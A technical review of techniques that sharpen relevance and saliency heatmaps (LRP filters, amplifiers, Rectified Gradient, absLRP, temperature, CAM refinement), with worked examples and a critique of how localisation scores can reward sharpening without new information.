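If all the shares are positive, each column of $D^{(l)} M^{(l)}$ sums to between 1 and $A$. If the shares have both signs, the total can change by more than a factor of $A$. For example, a neuron with relevance 2.6 might pass down +5 and −2.4 under the basic rule. If 5 is the largest value in the layer, $t = 0.5$ and $A = 2$, the amplifier doubles only the positive share, and the total becomes 7.6, nearly three times the original 2.6.

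In ordinary LRP, biases and stabilisers also change the total relevance, but we can say where the missing relevance went. The relevance that an amplifier adds doesn't correspond to any contribution in the network. Rescaling every layer to its old total would fix the sum, but pixel 1 would still rank above pixel 2.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argue for cleaning gradient maps layer by layer. Their method discards low-scoring units at every layer. As a control, they deleted all but the top 5% of pixels from the finished maps of other methods, and judged by eye that this didn't give the same clean result. Their explanation is that irrelevant background values can be small near the output but grow through repeated multiplication on the way back to the input, so in the finished map their size no longer separates them from the object. If that is right, it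 is better to filter inside the network, although filtering there also changes the map's meaning the most.

### The stroke study: strong spikes as noise

The filters came from work on stroke, in which Tjoa and colleagues trained 3D U-Nets to outline lesions in brain scans. A U-Net produces an output for every point in the scan, so it can show where the lesion is. The data came from the 2017 ISLES competition and covered 43 patients, with six types of MRI image for each. The researchers trained networks at four image sizes, and Series A was the four networks at the smallest size, 48 by 48 pixels per slice.

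The raw LRP maps were hard to use because a few points had so much relevance that the rest of the brain was invisible. Tjoa and colleagues suspected that strong signals reinforce one another from layer to layer and hide a useful pattern in the weaker ones. They also blamed poor training, which they thought could leave a network with negative weights that only offset excess noise.

To measure whether filtering helped, they defined the inclusivity of a region $b$ in a map $a$ as

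$$D(a,b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|b|}$$

Inclusivity is the fraction of $b$ that the map covers. For input inclusivity, $b$ is the part of the scan with high intensity, and for ground-truth inclusivity it is the real lesion. In series A, a 0.2-pass filter raised mean input inclusivity from 0.0079 to 0.2587. Clamp filters gave more obvious improvements at every threshold the researchers tried. When they used a pass filter with two cut-offs to remove the weakest signals as well, inclusivity fell almost to zero, even with the lower cut-off at 5%. They concluded that weak signals hold a lot of information.

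Inclusivity can't support that conclusion because it measures only coverage. A map that highlights the entire scan scores a perfect 1 for any region. The formula doesn't penalise relevance in the wrong place or test whether changing the scan changes the predicted lesion. Tjoa and colleagues call the value only a first indicator and advise readers to inspect the maps as well.

The 5% result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the cut-off is 5% of the maximum value, not the weakest 5% of the points. In a map with one point at 1 and 999 points at 0.01, a cut-off of 0.05 deletes 99.9% of the points. Coverage has to drop sharply there, whatever the weak values mean. So the result confirms that the maps were extremely spiky, but it is weak evidence about whether the network used the areas with weak relevance.

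Another reason for caution is that the brain outline in the filtered maps may come simply from the shape of the scan. The last step of LRP multiplies by the input, so dark regions of the scan tend to get little relevance, and the brain's shape can appear once the spikes are gone.

A filter that deletes strong relevance can still raise the largest relevance value when it is applied between layers during the backward pass. For one patient, the largest value in one channel rose from 1,242 in the raw map to 1,844 with a 0.4-pass filter between the layers. Applied to a finished map, the same filter would have left nothing above 497. The increase probably occurred because some of the deleted relevance would have cancelled positive relevance further down.

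The best threshold also varied between networks. A 0.2-clamp filter gave a sensible-looking map for one network in series A. For a network at the largest image size, a clamp at 0.1 kept the relevance inside the brain but didn't cover all of it, while a lower threshold covered the whole slice but added artefacts outside it. Tjoa and colleagues looked for a "sweet spot" by inspecting the maps, and they showed improvements only for patients whose lesions the network had outlined well.

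### Where the spikes may have come from

The LRP implementation may have caused the spikes. The equation in the stroke paper is the z-plus rule, but the algorithm in its appendix divides by the layer's full forward output, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Unless the code removed the negative weights first, this algorithm is the basic rule. Its only protection against near-zero denominators is a stabiliser of $10^{-9}$, which is far too small to help.

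Scores can become unbounded in these U-Nets because the algorithm skips batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales a layer's output before the activation function. A neuron can have a sum close to zero before normalisation and a large activation after it, so it receives a lot of relevance, which is then divided by a number close to zero. In a plain ReLU network, near-cancellation alone doesn't produce unbounded scores. Binder and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each batch-normalisation step has already been merged into the neighbouring layer, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

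Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, show that dividing by small numbers can make a heatmap unreliable even in a very simple setting. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on handwritten digits against an uneven grey background. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels with the highest relevance under the basic rule poorly indicated what it had recognised. They propose a rule without this division, which conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

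If the spikes in the stroke maps had the same origin, Tjoa and colleagues were right to call them noise but wrong about the cause. The study didn't include the obvious control, which was to merge the batch normalisation, apply the z-plus rule strictly, and see whether any spikes were left to filter.

### The MNIST study: strong relevance as signal

In *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, Tjoa and Guan followed four networks through training on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and found that the maps often became spikier as the networks improved. If spikes were a symptom of poor training, they should have faded.

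They tracked this with mean power, the average signal strength over the whole map after it is scaled to a fixed maximum. Mean power is low when a few points stand far above the rest and high when relevance is spread evenly. A fall in mean power during training therefore means that relevance is concentrating in fewer places.

Tjoa and Guan took this as a sign that strong relevance in these networks was learned. So they amplified strong relevance instead of suppressing it as in the stroke study, using $A = 2$ and threshold fractions of 0.5 and 0.7. In the resulting pictures, relevance outside the digits visibly drops. In their view, whether to suppress or amplify should depend on each network's trend in signal strength, which is hard to determine from a trained network with no record of its training.

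The trend is weaker evidence than it seems. Mean power falls when maps become more concentrated, which can happen because the network has learned to rely on a few important strokes or because larger positive and negative contributions now cancel inside its neurons.

The drop in relevance outside the digits doesn't show much either, because the amplifier makes weak relevance fade in any map that has relevance on both sides of the threshold, including the map of an untrained network. The pictures do show that the strongest relevance in the original maps was mostly on the digits, since otherwise the background would have become brighter. The amplifier only makes this easier to see.

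Tjoa and Guan also calculate an error by comparing maps with an assumed ground truth. In one version, the ground truth is the digit itself. This can count accurate maps as wrong, because a network may well use pixels outside the digit, such as the empty space on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8. In the other version, the ground truth is the amplified map with everything outside the digit removed. This is circular, because the amplified map is compared with a cropped version of itself. The error can only reflect how much relevance is left outside the digit, so it measures localisation.

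For a threshold fraction of 0.5, the main text gives an error of 0.015, but the supplement gives 0.15. The supplement probably has a misplaced decimal point, because a remark that the error is smaller fits only 0.015. The discrepancy matters little, since Tjoa and Guan explicitly say that they don't demonstrate a quantified improvement.

Nobody else appears to have used or tested the amplifier since. The closest thing to a test is Tjoa and Guan's (2020) experiment with the clamp filter in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated artificial images of cells in ten classes, so they knew which features distinguished the classes, and made heatmaps with eight methods on three networks. Then they clamped the maps at 10% of the maximum. Precision (how much of the marked area was correct) and recall (how much of the correct area was marked) both changed,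 "though not necessarily better".

That experiment clamped the finished maps before summing each pixel's red, green and blue values, which can change the order of the pixels. A pixel with relevance 1.0 in red and 0 in the other colours drops to 0.1, while a pixel with 0.1 in each colour stays at 0.3 and overtakes it. An amplitude transform is only certain to preserve the order if it is applied after the last sum. Even then, the clamp filter creates ties and the pass filter removes the top of the ranking.

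### Can size separate noise from signal?

The same research group treated strong relevance as noise in one set of networks and as signal in another. In *relevance propagation pytorch*, the programmer Kai Fischer (kaifishr, 2021) independently made the assumption behind the amplifier, that noise is more likely to be in the small values. His filter for VGG-16 passes on only the largest relevance values at each layer. With the z-plus rule and a filter that kept the top 5%, the map of a street scene focused on the castle in the background, the object to be explained. A traffic light that had been bright in the unfiltered map went almost completely black. Fischer counts this as an improvement, but he didn't cover the traffic light to see whether the castle score changed.

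Kim and colleagues have better evidence that some of what a map marks is uninformative. They replaced one corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random noise, and trained a network on the result. The gradient maps still marked the corner, although it contained no information about the class. But a non-zero gradient means that changing those pixels slightly would change the output slightly, so the network may have been responding to the corner even though it was irrelevant to the task. In that case, the map was right to mark it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that not all the noise in a map has to come from irrelevant features.

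Some newer image models fit neither assumption. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that in many of these models, a few tokens become far larger than the others. These tokens occur mostly in uniform areas, such as plain background, and cause bright artefacts in maps of the model's attention. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently highly active at these places across images.

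These tokens look like the spikes in the stroke maps, but *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises experiments in which they held information about the whole image. They were poor for predicting their own position or reconstructing their own pixels, but a classifier that used just one of them did better than one that used an ordinary token. The tokens stand out in activation size and attention, not relevance, so the comparison with LRP is loose. Still, if a relevance map had a spike over such a patch of sky, a pass filter would delete something the model used, and an amplifier would make the patch stand out even more, although its own content hardly mattered.

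## Which other methods sharpen a map by favouring strong relevance?

Like the fractional amplifier, many methods assume that weak relevance is mostly noise. Some act during the backward pass, where they control which signals reach the next layer and how strongly. Others rescale the finished map.

### Blocking weak signals at every layer

The method that Kim and colleagues proposed for cleaning gradient maps is called Rectified Gradient. It lets a gradient through a neuron only if the neuron's activation times that gradient is large enough. If $g_i$ is the gradient that arrives at neuron $i$, the rule is

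$$g_i \to \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } x_i g_i > T_l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T_l$ is a percentile of the scores in layer $l$, which keeps the gradient from becoming zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues use the 98th percentile in most of their comparisons, so about 2% of the neurons in each layer pass the threshold.

In a ReLU network, $x_i g_i$ is also the relevance that neuron $i$ gets under the basic rule. Rectified Gradient is therefore the basic rule with a very strict filter after every layer. Kai Fischer's filter for VGG-16 was similar but used the z-plus rule.

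Kim and colleagues trace the noise to the forward pass, where ReLU neurons respond to background features as well as to the object, and the network passes both on. To test whether the background mattered, they erased hidden activations in 100 small photographs. Erasing those over the object reduced the correct class's lead far more than erasing those over the background. The background therefore mattered less on average, but we can't tell from this whether the network used a particular bright patch.

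The percentile strongly affects what the map shows. In pictures of cabbage butterflies, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and the 80th percentile, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. Between the 80th and the 90th, the maps showed the butterfly together with flowers or grass, which Kim and colleagues thought might help the network recognise it. Above the 95th, mainly the spots on the wings remained. If the network did use the flowers or grass, a threshold this high gives the cleanest map but hides some of the evidence the network used.

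Rectified Gradient applies its threshold to the signed score, whereas the amplifier applies its threshold to the score's magnitude. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the contributions to an output are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one can pass, their rule keeps the 20, although the −100 is five times as large in magnitude. They argue that an explanation of the winning class should be based on what supported it. When they selected by magnitude in the lower layers instead, the maps often highlighted the background or missed the object's distinctive features.

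They also tested whether the marked pixels carry information about the class. They blanked out the pixels that a method ranked lowest, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured accuracy. Averaged over different amounts of blanking, accuracy was about 66% for Rectified Gradient, 61% for the next-best method and 56% for a random ranking. The differences were much smaller when they blanked out the highest-ranked pixels, where lower accuracy is better. Accuracy was then 53.9% for Rectified Gradient, 54.1% for the next-best method and 55.6% for a random ranking. Both tests measure what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

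*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) identifies a side effect of the method's last step, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. ImageNet models usually receive pixel values centred on zero, so mid-tone pixels get almost no relevance, regardless of how the network used them. The paper illustrates this with great grey owls and recommends dropping the multiplication. A grey background could look clean for the same reason, just as dark regions of the brain scans could under LRP.

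Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, prune LRP's backward pass and report that doing so at different layers makes the explanations sparser. They were thinking of genome sequences, where people can't pick out noise by eye as they might in a photograph. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) contrasts this with pruning a model to make it smaller. Pruned LRP leaves the network unchanged, and the sparse explanation depends on the input.

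Unlike rescaling, blocking has the drawback that a pixel feeding only blocked neurons loses all its relevance, which no later step of the backward pass can restore.

### Relevance as influence

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, the same part of an object often receives a lot of both positive and negative relevance. The two mostly cancel, which leaves scattered red and blue dots on an object that clearly mattered.

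Their solution is to measure how much influence a neuron has, regardless of its direction. At the layer before the output, they replace the contributions with their absolute values and rescale them to the original total. In the layers below, inputs with negative contributions receive positive relevance too. If $P_j$ is the sum of neuron $j$'s positive contributions and $N_j$ is the size of the sum of its negative ones, input $i$ first receives

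$$\bar{R}_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j} + \frac{|z_{ij}^-|}{P_j + N_j} \right) R_j$$

This distributes more relevance than came in. The method then subtracts an equal share of the surplus from each active neuron in the layer, which restores the total and makes the relevance of the least influential neurons negative.

The neuron from the earlier example has relevance 2 and contributions of +6, +2, −5 and −1. The formula gives its inputs 1.5, 0.5, 0.71 and 0.14, which add up to 2.86. If these four inputs are the whole layer, each of them loses 0.21:

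| | Input +6 | Input +2 | Input −5 | Input −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-plus rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative Attributing Propagation | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.5 | −0.07 |

The input that lowered the neuron's sum by 5 now scores higher than the input that raised it by 2. In these maps red means influential and blue means unimportant, so background that weakly supported the class can turn blue, and an object that strongly counted against the class can turn red. A reader used to ordinary LRP colours could easily misread such a map.

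Nam and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Only one of their three measures, the effect of disturbing image regions in order of relevance, tests faithfulness. The other two measure localisation, using the ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it and the overlap with a segmentation mask.

### Keeping only the positive half of the basic rule

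The z-plus rule gives each neuron the same say whether its inputs nearly cancel or not. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, regard this as a flaw. Their rule, absLRP, also ignores negative contributions, but it divides by the size of the neuron's total:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

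Vukadin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of two inputs and two hidden neurons. The inputs contribute +2 and −1 to the first neuron, and −5 and +6 to the second, so both neurons have an activation of 1. Under the z-plus rule, each neuron passes all its relevance to its one positive input, so each input gets 0.5. Under absLRP, the inputs get 2 and 6, or 0.25 and 0.75 after normalising. They argue that the second neuron should get more weight because its contributions are larger.

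Erasing the inputs doesn't clearly support either map. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs, the output is 2. Erasing the first input raises it to 6, and erasing the second leaves it at 2. So the first input lowers the output, although both rules give it positive relevance.

For an active ReLU neuron, $|z_j|$ equals $z_j$, so absLRP is the basic rule with the negative shares deleted. This brings back the problem that the alpha-beta rules were meant to solve. For the neuron with contributions of +5 from grass and −4.9 from a fence, and a relevance of 0.1, the z-plus rule gives the grass 0.1. absLRP gives the grass 5 and leaves out the fence that almost cancelled it, so the total relevance becomes 50 times what the neuron received.

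Yet Vukadin and colleagues describe the resulting maps as sparse and free of noise. Much of the noise reduction may come from a second change, borrowed from an earlier method called contrastive LRP. They start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the negative scores total −0.999, so evidence that supports all classes about equally nearly cancels out.

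Their own results are consistent with this. They made mosaics of four photographs, two of which showed the chosen class, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on those two. On VGG-16, the z-plus rule scored 0.506, about the same as chance, while contrastive LRP scored 0.833 and absLRP 0.885. On ResNet-50, absLRP and contrastive LRP scored almost the same, at 0.966 and 0.960. Their ablation study tests three variants, but none is absLRP without the contrastive start, which would be an obvious control.

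They also propose an overall score, which multiplies a measure of consistency under masking by a measure of class separation. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, absLRP scored 0.272 and the next-best method 0.207. The z-plus rule scored only 0.001, almost entirely because its maps look much the same for every class. Its consistency score was 0.318, not far behind absLRP's 0.396.

absLRP did less well on a vision transformer in ROAD, a test that removes pixels and fills the gaps with a blend of their surroundings. It ranked seventh of eight methods when the test removed the most relevant pixels first.

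Relative Attributing Propagation ranked fourth on the overall score for VGG-16, at 0.097, but scored 0.001 on ResNet-50. This may not be a fair test of the original method, because the formula that Vukadin and colleagues give for it also scales down the positive contributions, unlike Nam and colleagues' formula.

### Temperature

In the routing game that reproduces the alpha-beta rule, the temperature, written τ, sets how much the bonus for being unpredictable counts. The reward for choosing input $i$ is the logarithm of its contribution $z_i$ (its size, if the player is on the negative side), and the bonus is τ times the entropy of the choice. If $p_i$ is the probability of choosing input $i$, the player maximises

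$$\sum_i p_i \log z_i - \tau \sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one input to another gains nothing. This requires $\log z_i - \tau \log p_i$ to be the same for every input, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{z_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k z_k^{1/\tau}}$$

So the temperature raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before the neuron shares out its relevance. For contributions of 6 and 2, the shares are:

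| τ | Input 6 | Input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 (alpha-beta rule) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As τ approaches zero, the largest contribution receives all the relevance. The shares always add up to 1, so a low temperature sharpens the map without creating relevance, whereas the fractional amplifier can't sharpen without creating it. The sharpening still compounds with depth. If one path's share at τ = 1 is three times another's at each of five layers, it ends up with 243 times as much relevance. At τ = 0.5, it ends up with 59,049 times as much.

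In *Playing the Network Backward*, the temperature changes only the choice at each neuron. The rewards still come from the game at τ = 1, where they match the network's real activations. If the whole game ran at τ = 0.5, contributions of 6 and 2 would have a combined value of √(36 + 4), or about 6.3, instead of 8, and the explanation would describe a slightly different network.

A low temperature reduces the relevance of evidence spread over many inputs. Suppose one input contributes 6 and six others contribute 1 each. At τ = 1, the six weak inputs receive half of the relevance. At τ = 0.5, they receive 6/42, or 14%, although their joint contribution to the neuron is unchanged. A texture such as water or grass could lose relevance if it reaches a neuron through many small contributions. The paper warns that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the object that the network used. It also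 notes that a high temperature brings out more of the context, along with patterns from the network's architecture.

### Rescaling the finished map

A power transform applies the same idea to the pixel scores. If $M$ is the largest absolute value in the map, it replaces each score with

$$M \cdot \mathrm{sign}(R_i) \left( \frac{|R_i|}{M} \right)^p$$

The power transform raises each relevance value to a power $p$. Photo editors call this gamma correction, which is unrelated to the gamma rule. With $p = 2$, the values 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1.0, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Weak values fade smoothly, without the jump that the fractional amplifier makes at its threshold. In a single-layer model with only positive contributions, squaring the map gives the same picture as a temperature of 0.5. In a deep network the two differ, because the temperature, unlike the power transform, can change the ranking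 of the pixels.

With $p$ below 1, the transform brightens weak values instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) applied $p = 1/8$ to a map, which turns a value of 0.01 into 0.56. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71 because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels.

Their map was a class activation map (CAM), a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, enlarged to the size of the image. CAMs from deep layers are blurry, and those from shallow layers are detailed but noisy, so many researchers have tried to clean or combine them.

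Percentile thresholding sets the lowest scores to zero. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, use it as a first step on gradient-based CAMs, because they expect noise mainly where the activation is low. If $T_\theta$ is the score below which the lowest θ percent of the pixels fall, the rule is

$$R_i \to \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } R_i \ge T_\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

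A percentile threshold removes a fixed share of the pixels, however much noise there is. At θ = 20, it removes about 10,000 pixels from an image of 224 by 224. If the object fills the frame, many of these pixels belong to the object. If a fifth of the map is already zero, the threshold changes nothing.

Fusion-CAM then combines this map with a second one, made by masking parts of the image and measuring the class score. Where the two maps agree, it takes the higher value, and where they disagree, it moves towards the average. A pixel that the threshold deleted can therefore return if the second map marks it.

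Dekdegue and colleagues report that Fusion-CAM beat earlier CAM methods on several tests, including Average Drop, which measures how far the class score falls when the model is given only what the map highlights. The Average Drop result means little, because Domeniconi and colleagues found that a meaningless map with 0.5 at almost every pixel does about as well on that test as real CAMs. The deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of relevance, are better evidence.

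Clipping, like the clamp filter, caps the most extreme scores, usually to make a picture readable. It works against sharpening, because weaker scores look brighter once the peaks are capped. The choice of cap therefore affects how clean a published map looks. Kim and colleagues, for example, capped the scores in their figures at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles.

### Multiplying maps from several layers

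RefineCAM, the cleaning method of Domeniconi and colleagues, multiplies a detailed map from a shallow layer by the maps from deeper layers:

$$L_{\text{refined}} = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

It enlarges all the maps to the size of the image, multiplies them, and rescales the product to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel stays bright only if it scores high in every layer's map. Suppose an object pixel scores 0.9 in three maps and a background pixel scores 0.5 in all three. The products are 0.73 and 0.125, so the background falls from 56% of the object's brightness to 17%, even though its score was the same in every map. Multiplying three identical maps is the same as applying a power transform with $p = 3$.

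Real maps differ between layers, so multiplication can also change how pixels rank. A pixel with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has a product of 0.18, which places it below a pixel with two scores of 0.5, whose product is 0.25. A zero in any one map makes the pixel's final score zero. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover regions that the original maps missed. Dekdegue and colleagues raise a similar objection to Increment-CAM, an earlier method that multiplies two maps, because a near-zero value in either map can erase a region that the model used.

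Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using their own score, ARCC. It combines ROAD with measures of how similar the map stays when the model is given only the highlighted parts and how little of the image the map covers. RefineCAM raised the score for 13 of the 20 combinations of CAM method and network. On the ConvNeXt-Tiny network, for example, it raised one method's score from 0.47 to 0.65. On Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, it lowered the scores of four out of five methods, in one case from 0.28 to 0.09.

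Because ARCC rewards compact maps, sharpening alone can raise it. The paper's ablation study gives a rough idea of how much, by comparing the product with the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product. The two rank the pixels identically, so they get the same ROAD score, and any difference in ARCC must come from the brightness of the map. The product scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher for three of the five CAM methods. For the other two, the difference was 0.03 or less, and the geometric mean scored higher for one of them. Some of RefineCAM's smaller gains could therefore reflect higher contrast rather than a better choice of pixels.

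### How the methods compare

The last column of this table shows what happens to a pixel that had zero relevance before the method was applied. In a backward pass, a pixel's relevance can be zero because positive and negative shares cancelled, and a method that treats the two kinds of share differently can make the pixel visible. A finished map no longer contains the separate shares.

| Method | Acts on | Conserves relevance? | Can reorder pixels? | Can a pixel return from zero? |
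| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectified Gradient | Sign and size | No | Yes | Yes, if its shares had cancelled |
| Relative Attributing Propagation | Size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| absLRP | Sign | No | Yes | Yes, if its shares had cancelled |
| Temperature below 1 | Size | Yes, apart from biases and stabilisers | Yes | Only if β is above 0 |
| Power transform | Size | No | No | No |
| Percentile threshold | Size | No | No, but creates ties | Only with a second map |
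| Clipping | Size | No | No, but creates ties | No |
| Multiplying maps | Size | No | Yes | No |

A method that conserves relevance isn't necessarily safer than one that doesn't. A low temperature conserves relevance but can hide evidence the model used. A power transform changes the total but preserves the ranking, so a reader who knows $p$ can undo it.

### Averaging instead of amplifying

Noise can also be reduced without favouring strong values. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, makes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

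$$\bar{R}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} R(x + \xi_k)$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the noise added to copy $k$. Averaging tends to cancel relevance that changes at random from copy to copy, so even weak relevance remains if it is the same in every copy. Suppose a pixel has a steady relevance of 0.2 and a random part with a typical size of 1. If the random parts are independent across copies, averaging 100 maps shrinks them to about 0.1, and the steady 0.2 becomes visible. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to a single map would often delete that pixel and keep random spikes elsewhere.

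*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits placed over random photographs, where the background had no connection with the class. SmoothGrad raised localisation from 0.73 to 0.83 but lowered sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the relevance, from 0.63 to 0.53. More of the strongest relevance fell on the digit, even though the maps were less concentrated overall. Faithfulness barely changed, from 0.341 to 0.347.

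A drawback of averaging is that some of the maps explain noisy inputs that the model classifies differently from the original. Bykov and colleagues found that the usual amount of noise, 10% to 20% of the signal, is enough to push inputs across the boundary between classes and clearly lower the model's accuracy.

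## How much background relevance is removed, and can the score mislead?

Researchers commonly use three measures of localisation, and sharpening a map affects them very differently.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the mask:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

The object's share of relevance is the sum of its pixel scores divided by the sum of all pixel scores, and the rest is background relevance. This formula only makes sense if no score is negative. With an object pixel at +5 and background pixels at +1 and −2, it gives 5/4, or 125%. Dropping the negative score gives 83%, and taking absolute values gives 63%, so published shares depend on how the researchers handled negative scores.

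Top-k intersection, or relevance rank accuracy, depends only on how the pixels rank by relevance. For a mask of $K$ pixels, it is the fraction of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which checks only the highest-scoring pixel, and a version of the z-plus rule. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, the z-plus rule scored 76.9% with VGG-16. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. *Does Explainability Transfer* (2026) reports a similar problem on ImageNet photographs, where a random point lands in the object's box 61% of the time. It therefore uses the share inside an exact mask as its main localisation measure.

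A map can also score better on one measure and worse on another. Zhang and colleagues tested a contrastive version of their method, which subtracts a map for "not this class" from the map for the class. With GoogleNet, it raised the pointing-game score from 79.3% to 85.1%. But when they used the maps to draw a box around the main object, the error rate rose from 38.7% to 57.0%. The contrastive map usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough to locate the object but not to draw a box around all of it.

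### Raising the share without new information

Suppose a map has 4 object pixels with a relevance of 0.8 each and 100 background pixels with a relevance of 0.1 each. The object's total relevance is 3.2 and the background's is 10, so the object's share is only 24%. The table shows the effect of doubling every value above half the maximum, as a fractional amplifier does, and of squaring every value instead.

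| Map | Object total | Background total | Object's share | Top 4 pixels on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.2 | 10 | 24% | 4 |
| Values above half the maximum doubled | 6.4 | 10 | 39% | 4 |
| All values squared | 2.56 | 1 | 72% | 4 |

Squaring the values cuts the background's share from 76% to 28%, although it keeps the pixels in the same order and uses no information about the network beyond the original map. Cubing them would cut the background's share to 5%. Top-k intersection and the pointing game give a perfect score in every row.

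Sharpening can lower the object's share of the relevance. If the 4 strong pixels were background and the 100 weak ones were the object, squaring would lower the object's share from 76% to 28%.

### One rule for every layer, or different rules

The first large comparison of LRP settings, *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), used only the share. It tested composites, which had spread among LRP users without much evidence. A composite uses the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, rather than one rule throughout. Some composites also use a flat rule in the first layer, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

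Kohlbrenner and colleagues made heatmaps for the predictions of two networks. They used about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 for CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for VGG-16. They then measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the object's bounding box. An object counts as small here if its box covers at most a quarter of the picture.

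| Setting | CaffeNet, all objects | CaffeNet, small objects | VGG-16, all objects | VGG-16, small objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 32% | 10% | 55% | 13% |
| Basic rule throughout | 48% | 24% | 63% | 24% |
| Z-plus rule throughout | 40% | 16% | 70% | 31% |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 45% | 21% | 71% | 33% |
| Composite with z-plus | 54% | 31% | 69% | 35% |
| Composite with α = 2, β = 1 and flat first layer | 53% | 31% | 71% | 40% |

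(Two VGG-16 results have the same label in the paper. The figures for α = 2, β = 1 throughout are the ones that fit its text.)

On CaffeNet, switching from the basic rule to the z-plus rule increased background relevance from 52% to 60%. Many VOC photographs show several kinds of object, and an alpha-beta rule used throughout the network tends to mark all of them, whichever class it is supposed to explain, so some of this "background" relevance falls on other objects. The composite with z-plus reduced background relevance to 46%. VGG-16 is deeper, so the basic rule's maps are noisier, and there the z-plus rule did reduce background relevance, from 37% to 30%.

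Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently beat the other methods. This is true for small objects and for the size-weighted score they use to rank the methods, which divides the share by the fraction of the picture that the box covers. But on the plain ImageNet average, using the z-plus rule in every layer did slightly better than the composite with z-plus.

They also checked whether the networks relied on the objects at all by covering either the box or everything outside it with the dataset's average colour. The class score fell more when the object was hidden, so it's reasonable to expect more relevance on the object than elsewhere, but the test doesn't establish what the share should be. If CaffeNet gets some of its evidence from the surroundings, part of that 46% belongs in the map.

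Researchers still use this measure, including in *Playing the Network Backward*.

### When the share and the ranking disagree

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) reports both the share and top-k intersection, which makes it easier to see whether a higher share comes with a better pixel ranking. The heatmaps were compared with boxes on up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The table lists the share first and top-k intersection second, both for networks with batch normalisation merged into the neighbouring layers. Both composites use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers.

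| Network | Z-plus throughout | Composite with z-plus | Composite with α = 2, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.71 |

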